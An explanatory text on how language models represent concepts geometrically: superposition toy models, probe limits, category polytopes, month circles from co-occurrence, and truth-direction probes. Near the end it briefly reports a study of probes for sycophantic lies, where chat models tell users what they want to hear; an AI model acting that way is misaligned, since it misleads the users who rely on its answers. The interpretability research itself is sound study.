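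The calculation shows that superposition is possible, but not that training produces it. Researchers had suspected for some time that it does, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave what they believed was the first clear demonstration. They invented their own data, so they knew exactly which concepts it contained. Each input was a list of n amounts. Each amount was zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the list into d numbers and tried to rebuild it:

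$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the directions of the concepts. Training minimised the squared error, with a larger weight on the errors of more important concepts.

Without the ReLU, the best such network does the same thing as principal component analysis, and storing more than d concepts never lowers the error. The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference. Suppose two equally important concepts share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8, so the two readouts are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU changes the second to 0, which is correct. The input (0, 0.5) is also recovered correctly. The output is wrong only when both concepts are active. For example, (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and an output of (0.3, 0).

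If each concept is active with probability p, both are active with probability p², and sharing the dimension gives an average squared error of p²/3. Giving the whole dimension to one concept and always guessing the average for the other gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05, the errors are about 0.0008 and 0.016, so sharing reduces the error by a factor of about 19.

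In networks with five concepts of different importance and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found different arrangements as they increased the sparsity:

| Sparsity | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important concepts are perpendicular; the other three are missing |
| 80% | Four concepts form two pairs of opposites; the fifth is missing |
| 90% | All five concepts form a pentagon |

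Neighbouring vectors in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine is about 0.31. This causes positive interference, which the ReLU doesn't remove by itself. The network compensates with a slightly negative $b$, which pushes small positive readings below zero, and with slightly longer vectors.

They also trained networks with 400 equally important concepts and 30 dimensions. To describe the results, Elhage and colleagues defined the fraction of a dimension that a concept has to itself as

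$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. In a pair of opposites, each concept has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In an equilateral triangle the cosines are −1/2, so each has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The measured values clustered at such fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. The concepts had split into small groups, each in its own subspace perpendicular to the others, so that concepts interfered only within their group.

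These shapes depend on the concepts being independent and equally frequent. When one of five concepts became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon was replaced by two pairs of opposites, and the model stopped representing the rare concept. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the geometry is at least partly specific to their set-up and call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

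*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) compares a similar toy model with real language models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, which have about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers treated each token as a concept and its unembedding vector as the concept's direction. Vocabularies are much larger than d, so these vectors can't all be perpendicular, and no arrangement of them can keep every cosine below about $1/\sqrt d$. In the real models, the average squared cosine fell roughly in proportion to 1/d as the models got wider. Liu and colleagues argue that this drop in interference is an important reason why larger models predict text better. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell roughly as $d^{-0.91}$, close to the 1/d that they expect from interference.

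This is evidence of superposition in trained models, but only for tokens at the output. It doesn't show that training arranged the vectors carefully, because random vectors also have an average squared cosine of 1/d. The loss is hard to interpret too, because wider models usually have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the number of layers contributes to the loss.

### Storing a concept and reading it

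The noise of 0.125 was for a typical set of 64 active concepts. Garg and colleagues instead ask how many dimensions are enough to guarantee a small error for every possible set of $k$ active concepts. They separate two of the claims described earlier. Linear representation means that $h = \sum_j z_j a_j$, where $a_j$ is concept $j$'s representation vector. Linear access means that there is a probe vector $b_i$ for which $b_i \cdot h$ is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of $z_i$.

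Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies linear representation without linear access, is about recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most entries are zero. One of its main ideas is Candès and Tao's restricted isometry condition, which requires the map from lists to measurements to almost preserve the length of every sparse list, treated as a vector. The map can't do this for all lists, because it compresses n dimensions into d. But if two different lists each have k nonzero entries, their difference has at most 2k, so a map that roughly preserves the length of every list with at most 2k nonzero entries can't send both to the same point. Elhage and colleagues expected the matrix $W$ in their toy models to be almost perpendicular in this sense.

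To recover the list, we search among all lists that would produce $h$ for the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This is similar to the search that defines dictionary learning, and a neural network layer can't do it in one step. Garg and colleagues show that restricting ourselves to linear probes has a cost:

| How we read the concepts | Dimensions for n concepts, k active |
|---|---|
| Search for the sparsest explanation | $O(k \log(n/k))$ are enough |
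| Linear probes | $O(k^2 \log n)$ are enough |
| Linear probes | $\Omega\big(\tfrac{k^2}{\log k} \log(n/k)\big)$ are necessary |

$O$ and $\Omega$ leave out constant factors, which for the probes depend on $\varepsilon$. Doubling the number of active concepts roughly doubles the dimensions needed for the search, but roughly quadruples them for linear probes. For a fixed $k$, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions with either method.

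The $k^2$ comes from allowing for the worst case, in which all $k$ active concepts interfere in the same direction. If every cosine is below $\varepsilon/k$, their total error still can't exceed $\varepsilon$. Substituting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ into the bound for random vectors gives a dimension proportional to $k^2 \log n$.

To show that we can't do much better, Garg and colleagues consider the n × n table of dot products $b_i \cdot a_j$. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and at most d of its rows can be linearly independent because the vectors have only d coordinates. A theorem by Alon implies that such a table has a large off-diagonal entry if d is too small. The same is true of the smaller table for any large enough subset of the concepts, so there must be many interfering pairs. Some concept then has at least 2k others that each shift its reading by more than $\varepsilon/k$.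 At least k of these shift it in the same direction, so an input with only k of those concepts active causes an error greater than $\varepsilon$.

The guarantee covers even the worst combinations of active concepts, so it is much harder to meet than good performance on typical inputs. For 100,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions with a tolerance of 0.5, the bound for random vectors guarantees correct readings for only four active concepts, whereas 64 caused little trouble on average. A language model could exceed the theoretical limit if the worst combinations rarely occur in text. Garg and colleagues didn't test their theorems on a trained model.

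They also prove that adding a constant and a ReLU to the probes doesn't substantially improve the bound when concepts are simply present or absent. The ReLU can turn a small false reading into zero, as in the toy models, but it never reverses the order of two readings, so it can't separate cases that a threshold couldn't. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder has this form, so the limit applies to it too. Similarly, the next layer of a model can't read out all the stored concepts at once, because each of its neurons is only one probe.

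The guarantee also allows the representation vectors to be far from perpendicular to each other, as long as each probe vector is nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' representation vectors. Suppose we start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors $c_i$. We get the representation vectors by adding three times a shared unit vector to every $c_i$, and the probe vectors by adding three times a different shared unit vector. If the shared vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the $c_i$, the probes still work. But any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, while a concept's own representation and probe vectors have a cosine of only about 0.1. This can't happen if all the representation and probe vectors have lengths close to 1. Garg and colleagues use this construction to explain why the encoder and decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder can differ without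 either being the "true" direction of the concept.

### When concepts occur together

Interference can also help when concepts are correlated. Suppose two words always appear together, each with a value of 1 when present. We can store both in one dimension by giving each the coordinate $1/\sqrt 2$. When the words are present, $h = \sqrt 2$ and each readout is $\sqrt 2 \times 1/\sqrt 2 = 1$, the correct value. Half of each readout comes from the word itself and half from interference by the other word.

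*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) calls this constructive interference. It works without a ReLU and with smaller weights. The two squared coordinates in the example add up to 1, whereas two vectors of length 1 would give 2. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, therefore favours constructive interference.

Elhage and colleagues had also tested correlated concepts. Their networks made these concepts perpendicular where possible, put them side by side when there wasn't enough room, and merged them into one direction when there was even less. The concepts in each correlated set were always active together, but their amounts were independent, so a network couldn't recover both amounts in a pair from one shared number.

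To get more realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used Wikipedia text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out common ones such as prepositions, and recorded with ones and zeros which of them occurred in each passage of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained the network from the toy models to compress and rebuild these lists. With 200 dimensions, the vectors of words with related meanings, such as sports terms, formed clear clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay brought them back.

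The word "Beatles" shows how both kinds of interference can affect one concept. When it was the only word in the input, the network hardly recovered it. But in 81% of the real passages that contained it, the other words improved the reconstruction. In similar passages without the word, the ReLU and a negative constant suppressed most of the false signal. "December" helped the network recover "Christmas" in the same way.

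Prieto and colleagues also tested which words a linear decoder could recover from the 800 dimensions, counting a word as recovered if the decoder explained at least half of its variance. The linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 required a nonlinear decoder. Words that the network recovered poorly still formed clusters by meaning, so such clusters don't show that a network has stored each concept accurately.

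These networks only have to encode which words are present, so they aren't language models. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters, and a circle of months, in a small transformer, but they trained it to list the words that had appeared so far instead of predicting the next one. They don't have a complete theory of when a network will filter interference and when it will exploit it. Still, the results give a reason to expect related concepts in language models to have overlapping directions, and they show that a circle of months can arise even if each month has its own direction.

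Correlations can't explain every such arrangement. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict the relative position of two US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver, on data in which every pair of cities was equally common. A linear probe on the network's city vectors could still predict the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training, explaining 98% of the variance. The map came from the task, since coordinates make it easy to compare positions.

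## Why are related concepts arranged as they are?

In the toy networks, words with related meanings had overlapping vectors, and in one network the vectors for cities formed a map. Researchers have reported similar arrangements in trained language models, where categories form polytopes, word pairs form parallelograms and months form a circle. Some of these arrangements follow from the statistics of text, while others would appear in almost any collection of high-dimensional vectors.

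### Categories as polytopes

For concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", Park et al. describe an attribute $w$ by the set $Y(w)$ of tokens that have it. One attribute is subordinate to another if its set lies inside the other's, as $Y(\text{mammal})$ lies inside $Y(\text{animal})$. They again use the causal inner product, so let $g(y)$ be the whitened unembedding vector of token $y$.

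Their definition of a representation is stricter than the earlier one for word pairs. Adding the vector for "animal" must make animal words more likely without changing the odds between subordinate concepts, such as mammal and bird. All animal words must therefore get the same boost. If the vector had a larger dot product with "cat" than with "dog", adding it would favour cats over dogs. With a suitable origin and length, the vector $\ell_w$ then satisfies

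$$\ell_w \cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} \lVert \ell_w \rVert^2 & \text{if } y \in Y(w) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that every mammal word has the whitened vector (1, 1), every bird word has (1, −1), and all other words have (0, 0). The vector for "animal" is then (1, 0), which has a dot product of 1 with every animal word and 0 with the rest. The vector for "mammal" is (1, 1), and the one for "bird" is (1, −1). The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1), perpendicular to the animal vector itself. Park et al. prove that this holds in general:

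$$\ell_w \perp (\ell_z - \ell_w) \quad \text{whenever } z \text{ is subordinate to } w.$$

Similarly, the step from plant to animal is perpendicular to the step from mammal to bird.

A category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, is represented by the smallest convex shape that contains the vectors of its values. The shape is a line segment for two values, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Park et al. call the general shape a polytope.

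### The WordNet test

Park et al. took their hierarchy from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links each set to more general ones. They kept the sets with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary, counting the words of all more specific sets, which left 593 noun sets and 364 verb sets. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. For each set, they estimated $\ell_w$ from 70% of its words by looking for a direction along which those words have nearly the same value, far from zero. For the held-out 30%, the dot product of each word's unembedding vector with $\ell_w$, divided by $\lVert \ell_w \rVert^2$, was close to 1, as predicted. For random words it was close to 0. When they randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors to tokens, it was also close to 0 for the held-out words.

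They then added the vector for a general contrast to the embedding and measured the change in log-odds for pairs of words:

| Contrast added | Change for its own word pairs | Subordinate contrast | Change for its word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

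The subordinate contrasts hardly change on average, but the change varies between word pairs (the ± values are standard deviations over pairs). A change of 1.22 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 3.4. Adding the animal vector therefore favours some mammals over some reptiles, and some reptiles over some mammals, so the theorem's equal boost holds only approximately.

The cosine between $\ell_{\text{parent}}$ and $\ell_{\text{child}} - \ell_{\text{parent}}$ was close to 0 for most of the hierarchy, with similar results for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B. Without whitening, it wasn't close to 0. Since unrelated vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, Park et al. added a control in which a random concept replaced the parent, and the cosine moved far from 0. This control shows that a child's vector overlaps with its parent's, but it doesn't show whether the near-zero cosines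 are only an effect of high dimension. For two unrelated, perpendicular vectors $p$ and $z$ of equal length, the cosine between $p$ and $z - p$ is $-1/\sqrt 2$, or about −0.71, so replacing the parent with an unrelated vector would give a large negative value in either case.

Some of that overlap comes from the estimation method. In another control, with shuffled unembedding vectors, the step from parent to child was still perpendicular to the parent. Park et al. attribute this to averaging. Suppose the parent category has three tokens with perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the child has only the first. The averages are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1, 0, 0), and the step between them is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Its dot product with the parent is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The dot product is also zero for any subset of any set of perpendicular vectors of equal length, whatever the words mean.

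To remove this effect, they drew 70% of the tokens separately for each concept, so that the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. The cosine then stayed near 0 for the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. The calculation with averages gives a similar value, about −0.24, for random vectors when the child has half of its parent's tokens. The cosine doesn't shift this way for real animal words because they share a component, so different samples of them have similar averages.

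### The same test with meaningless categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues ran Park et al.'s code on categories that should not have this geometry. One set had five categories, each containing about 100 random objects unrelated to the category's name. Another set was made up of emotions such as joy and sadness. They also replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one. The perpendicular steps and the polytopes appeared in every case.

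Their explanation starts with the case where the vocabulary is no larger than the number of dimensions. Whitening can then make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, so every hierarchy we invent passes the test, for the reason shown by the three-token example. (Their example adds the token vectors instead of averaging them, which doesn't give zero, but the argument works with averages.) Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, but its token vectors can still be nearly perpendicular, as random ones are. The polytopes are even easier to explain. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and a few random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are almost certain to form the corners of a polytope in the same way.

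Golechha and colleagues also object that joy and sadness should point in opposite directions instead of being perpendicular. This objection is weaker because Park et al.'s definition doesn't require opposite directions. In the example above, the mammal and bird vectors are perpendicular even though nothing is both a mammal and a bird.

The controls undermine most of the polytope result, and a plot of perpendicular steps for one category isn't evidence for it either. But the controls don't explain why a vector estimated from 70% of a category's words can be used to identify the rest. That wouldn't work for a random category, whose words share no component beyond chance. The controls also don't explain the similarity between siblings. In Gemma, concepts with the same parent, such as mammal and bird, had clearly similar vectors, and shuffling made them nearly perpendicular. So the evidence supports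 a shared "animal" component better than it supports exact right angles.

All these results concern single tokens at the output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) extend the question to intermediate layers and to names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth, an example of a baseball player. They look for linear maps that predict a general concept's representation from that of a more specific one.

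### Parallelograms and lattices

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes "crystals" among the atoms of sparse autoencoders. These are groups of atoms that form parallelograms, as in word-vector arithmetic, or trapezoids, whose two parallel sides differ in length.

The parallelograms were poor until Li and colleagues removed directions for irrelevant properties such as word length. If one coordinate recorded the number of letters, the step from "man" to "woman" would add 2 to it and the step from "king" to "queen" only 1, so the four words wouldn't form a parallelogram even if the gender difference were the same in both pairs. At a larger scale, they found that atoms whose latents tend to be active on the same texts lie near each other. The atoms for mathematics and code, for example, form one region. Since the atoms come from an SAE, such regions could reflect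 the SAE's training as well as the model.

Xiong treats a concept as the region where all its attributes exceed their thresholds. "Eagle" has the attributes of "bird" plus the ability to hunt, so its region lies inside the one for "bird". The overlap of two concepts' regions corresponds to their most general common subconcept, called their meet. The most specific concept that covers both is their join. If every two concepts in a set have a meet and a join, the set is a lattice.

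Xiong proves that thresholded attribute directions always produce a lattice. But so does any table of which objects have which attributes, even a random one, so finding a lattice is no more informative than finding a polytope. The useful test is whether the lattice matches known facts. Xiong built five datasets from WordNet, covering animals, plants, food, events and cognition, and reports that the embeddings recover much of their structure. GPT-4o chose the attributes and decided which words have them, so the comparison is partly between two language models.

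### Why training might produce directions

Jiang and colleagues try to explain parallel steps with a simplified model of text, which has a list of concepts with two possible values each. A context fixes some of these values and leaves others open, and the next token determines them all. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, and then "king" or "queen" determines gender.

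Suppose that the log-odds of the female word over the male one are the same number $r$ for every such pair of words and in every context that leaves gender open. If $f$ is the embedding of one of these contexts, then

$$f \cdot \big(g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})\big) = r = f \cdot \big(g(\text{woman}) - g(\text{man})\big),$$

where $g$ now denotes the plain unembedding vectors. Subtracting one side from the other shows that the two steps can differ only in directions that none of these contexts use. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent. In real text they often aren't, since the odds of a female word are different for monarchs and for nurses.

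Jiang and colleagues' main argument doesn't need independence. It concerns contexts that do settle the gender. There the wrong word has a probability of zero, which a softmax can only approach by making the logits differ more and more. Call the step between the two words $\Delta$, and let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the embeddings of a context that settles the gender as female or as male. The relevant part of the loss is approximately

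$$e^{-f_1 \cdot \Delta} + e^{f_0 \cdot \Delta}.$$

Training keeps making $\Delta$ longer, and its initial direction matters less and less. Gradient descent is known to bring the direction closer to the one that separates $f_1$ from $f_0$ by the widest margin. With $f_1$ = (2, 1) and $f_0$ = (−2, 1), that direction is (1, 0). The loss for every word pair contains the same two embeddings, so the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" approach the same direction.

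The proof assumes fixed embeddings, covers only this part of the loss, and guarantees parallel steps only in the limit of infinite training. Jiang and colleagues also obtained linear representations in simulations without these simplifications, even when the dependencies between concepts were chosen at random.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, allow concepts with more than two values and text that doesn't fully determine them. Let $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ be all possible combinations of concept values. Their theorem is that the last activation vector of a text $x$ is approximately

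$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c_1 \mid x),\; \log p(c_2 \mid x),\; \ldots\big] + b,$$

for some fixed matrix $A$ and vector $b$. So what is linear is the logarithm of the probability of each combination, given the text. If English and French were the only concept, moving from 50% to 90% certainty of French would change the log-odds by 2.2, and moving from 90% to 99% would change them by another 2.4. Two nearly equal steps along one direction would therefore correspond to very different changes in probability. On this account, the position along a concept direction measures how strongly the text supports the concept, which needn't be how intense the concept is.

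The theorem assumes that the model has learned the true probabilities of the next token and that the text nearly determines the concepts. It also requires one more token than there are dimensions, chosen so that the differences between their unembedding vectors span the whole space. Yet the probabilities of the concepts must be nearly the same given any of these tokens. This seems hard to satisfy, because if the tokens span every direction, some should differ in language or gender, and a French token makes French much more probable than an English token does.

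### When the best representation is not linear

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove results about when networks that classify their inputs represent concepts linearly. The true label probabilities are the softmax of $W^*z$, where $z$ is the list of concept values. The rank of $W^*$, written $n'$, is the number of independent ways the concepts affect the labels. If the network's representation has at least $n'$ dimensions, every optimal solution is linear in $z$, apart from components that the network's output ignores. If it has fewer, the optimal solution is generally nonlinear in $z$.

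A linear map with too few dimensions must discard the same directions for every input, whereas a nonlinear map can discard different details for different inputs. Zhou and Klindt tested this with $n' = 8$ and representations of 2 to 10 dimensions. Below 8 dimensions, a nonlinear encoder matched the true probabilities better than a linear one, and from 8 dimensions on, both matched them almost perfectly.

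Representations can still be linear under superposition. There can be many more concepts than $n'$ if the labels depend only on a compressed combination of them. The optimum is then a linear image of the concept values, and sparse concepts remain recoverable if no two different sparse lists of values produce the same vector. The theorem doesn't determine whether language fits this linear case. That depends on how many independent ways the context affects the next token, compared with the width of the model.

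### Why months form a circle

A linear representation in Zhou and Klindt's sense can still contain curves, if the concept values themselves lie on one. Another line of theory derives the shapes from the frequency with which words appear near each other. It applies most directly to word2vec, the 2013 method behind much of the work on word vectors. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the table

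$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac12 (P_{ij} + P_i P_j)} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together, and $P_i P_j$ is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. An eigenvector of $M$ is a vector that multiplication by $M$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate for every word. If we keep all the eigenvectors and no eigenvalue is negative, the dot product of the vectors for words $i$ and $j$ is exactly $M_{ij}$.

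Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. So $M_{ij} = m(s)$, where $s$ is the number of months from $i$ to $j$ around the year. Give each month $j$ the value $\cos(2\pi k j/12)$, a wave with $k$ cycles per year. Multiplying this pattern by $M$ gives month $i$ the value

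$$\sum_s m(s) \cos\frac{2\pi k (i+s)}{12} = \Big[\sum_s m(s)\cos\frac{2\pi k s}{12}\Big] \cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12}.$$

The sine terms cancel because $m$ is the same for $s$ months forward as for $s$ months back. The result is the original wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector and the bracket is its eigenvalue. The corresponding sine wave has the same eigenvalue.

To see which waves dominate, suppose $m$ is 1.5 for a month with itself, 1 for neighbouring months, 0.5 for months two apart and 0 beyond that. The eigenvalues are then:

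| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Number of eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.73 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1 |

The wave with 0 cycles is the same for all months and disappears when we subtract their average. The two largest remaining components are a cosine and a sine with one cycle per year. Plotting one against the other spaces the months equally around a circle. With these invented numbers, the circle accounts for only 55% of the variance, and the plane where the months go round twice accounts for another 30%. If we add one of that plane's two coordinates to the circle as a height, the curve rises and falls twice around the circle, like the edge of a saddle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) compares this shape to a Pringle.

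The circle depends on neighbouring months co-occurring more often than distant ones. If each month co-occurred only with itself, all twelve eigenvalues would be equal, and the months would be twelve perpendicular vectors with no preferred order.

Years run along a line with two ends, so the leading waves after the constant span roughly half a cycle and one full cycle. The first orders the years from early to late, and the second separates the middle from both ends, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. Karkada and colleagues report that their predictions match word embeddings, text embedding models and large language models.

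They also removed every sentence that mentions two months, and the circle persisted with a moderate number of dimensions. They explain this by a hidden variable, such as the season, that affects many words. Words like "snow" and "beach" still occur with different months, and these co-occurrences are enough to determine the order of the months. This makes it difficult to trace a circle to any particular set of sentences.

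*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* extends the argument to other symmetries. For words whose co-occurrence depends only on their distance on a sphere, functions called spherical harmonics take the place of the waves. The first few are the three coordinates of a point on the sphere. The theory reproduces a spherical arrangement of stars and other celestial objects that researchers had found in language models.

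### Distance along a curve

In the months example, all the vectors have the same length, so the cosine between two of them is $m(s)/1.5$. It is 2/3 for adjacent months, 1/3 for months two apart, and 0 for all larger intervals. January is therefore equally far from April and July in a straight line, about 1.41 if we scale the vectors to length 1. But if we follow the curve from month to month, each step has length 0.82, so the distance is 2.45 to April and 4.90 to July, in proportion to the interval.

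*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) develops this idea for continuous concepts. It assumes that cosine similarity depends on how far apart two values of the concept are. Over a short distance $\delta$, a smooth similarity of this kind falls below 1 by about $a\delta^2$, for some constant $a$. The squared distance between two unit vectors is twice this amount, so the straight-line distance is about $\sqrt{2a}\,\delta$. Adding up many short steps gives a path whose length is proportional to the distance between the concept values. The paper's examples include days of the week and colour names, according to *feature manifolds*, an essay on this work.

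The result gives a reason to use cosine similarity for near neighbours but to be careful with it for distant values, where it may not show which values are closer. The result also depends on finding enough intermediate values to follow the curve.

### Hierarchies from the same statistics

Nava and Wyart apply the co-occurrence argument to hierarchies. In their data, words closer in WordNet co-occur more often, and the average $M_{ij}$ falls roughly exponentially with the number of links $s$ between them. For a tree of organisms, they use $1.967\,e^{-1.235\,s}$. The tree has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and then "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish".

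With that formula, the largest eigenvalue is about 3.5, and its eigenvector has the same sign for all seven words. The next eigenvalue is about 2.7, and its eigenvector is positive for plants and negative for animals. The next two eigenvalues are both 1.8, and their eigenvectors separate flower from tree and bird from fish. Nava and Wyart prove that in regular trees, broad distinctions always come before the corresponding finer ones, as long as co-occurrence is positive and decreases with distance.

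In tests on many 15-word trees from WordNet, the leading eigenvectors matched the theory's prediction much better than a shuffled baseline did. This held for both word2vec embeddings and the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B.

Nava and Wyart also repeated Park et al.'s test, with the separate 70% samples, on vectors calculated from the exponential formula alone. The step from parent to child was again nearly perpendicular to the parent, although nobody had trained these vectors to predict text or to steer between birds and fish without affecting other concepts. They therefore conclude that this geometry needn't come from a special mechanism for hierarchies. Their result also fits the earlier controls, in which real categories passed the 70% test and shuffled ones failed. Real categories pass because words in the same branch co-occur, but passing doesn't show that the model uses the hierarchy.

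The theory is exact only for word2vec-type embeddings, and the test leaves out ambiguous words. A transformer computes a new vector for a word in each context, and the statistics of word pairs don't determine what its later layers do with a circle or a tree.

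## Are concepts in real models single directions?

Word statistics can predict a shape, but we have to experiment on a trained transformer to learn what it stores and uses. Most of the evidence for single directions comes from linear probes, and truth is one of the concepts researchers have studied most closely.

### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a truth direction in the LLaMA-2 models. They used simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", along with Spanish translations, comparisons of numbers, and negated versions of the same statements. The negations matter because true sentences tend to be likely. For the city statements, truth has a 0.85 correlation with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives the sentence. For the negated city statements, the correlation is −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country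 after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that had learned to detect likely text would therefore do badly on negations.

To find where a model stores whether a statement is true, researchers ran it on the claim that Toronto is in Canada and saved the activation vectors. They then inserted these vectors, one at a time, into a run on the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, using a prompt that had the model judge whether the claim was true. Vectors from the end of the sentence, including the one at the full stop, shifted the answer towards "TRUE". At those positions, true and false statements formed clearly separate groups. Changing the activation vectors along the directions found by probes could make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is evidence that the model uses the information the probes decode.

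However, different kinds of statements didn't always give the same truth direction. The directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but aligned in the 70-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in the early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned in later layers.

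Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second concept is mixed in, such as how closely the words are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". Suppose the first coordinate is truth and the second is association, with a strength of $a$:

| Statement | Activation vector |
|---|---|
| True, without "not" | $(1, a)$ |
| False, without "not" | $(-1, -a)$ |
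| True, with "not" | $(1, -a)$ |
| False, with "not" | $(-1, a)$ |

If we train a probe only on statements without "not", a natural choice of weights is $(1, a)$. This probe gives a true negated statement a score of $1 - a^2$. For $a = 2$ the score is $-3$, so the probe gets every negated statement wrong. For $a = 1$ the score is 0. For $a = 1/2$ it is 0.75, so the probe works. These cases match the opposite, perpendicular and aligned directions, respectively. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$, which we could find by training on both kinds of statement, works in all three cases.

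Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed this change through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a probe that always scores false statements above true ones. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negations, their AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10 and became high only in the middle layers.

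Poulis and colleagues also compared a direction that reverses under negation with one that doesn't. At layer 7, the first explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the second about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the second explained more. In earlier work, Bürger and colleagues analysed only layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. The newer results suggest that layer 12 is partway through a shift from the first direction to the second.

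Truth directions are also less reliable when the model has to compute an answer. Poulis and colleagues found accurate probes only in later layers for equations such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 and for counting how many of five cities are in Germany. The directions of these probes also stabilized less clearly from layer to layer than those of probes for recalled facts.

### One truth direction or many?

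Several studies train a probe on one dataset and test it on another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for three factual-recall datasets transferred to one another, but that probes generally failed on new tasks. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which the paper calls near-orthogonal. That threshold is loose, because random directions in such large spaces have cosines close to 0, so a value of 0.3 or 0.4 would mean that the probes share a good deal.

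*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) gives a clearer case. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on another dataset, HaluEval. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and the cosine between the two directions had an absolute value of only 0.08. Training on several datasets together improved transfer by 23 to 42 percentage points in three instruction-tuned models, but by at most about 5 points in the GPT-2 base models.

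Directions can also differ between kinds of lying. In Llama-3.3-70B, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, but probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, didn't transfer to those five. Transfer between sycophancy and the other kinds was much better in base models than in chat models, so chat training apparently moved the directions apart. A single probe trained on all the kinds still did well on each.

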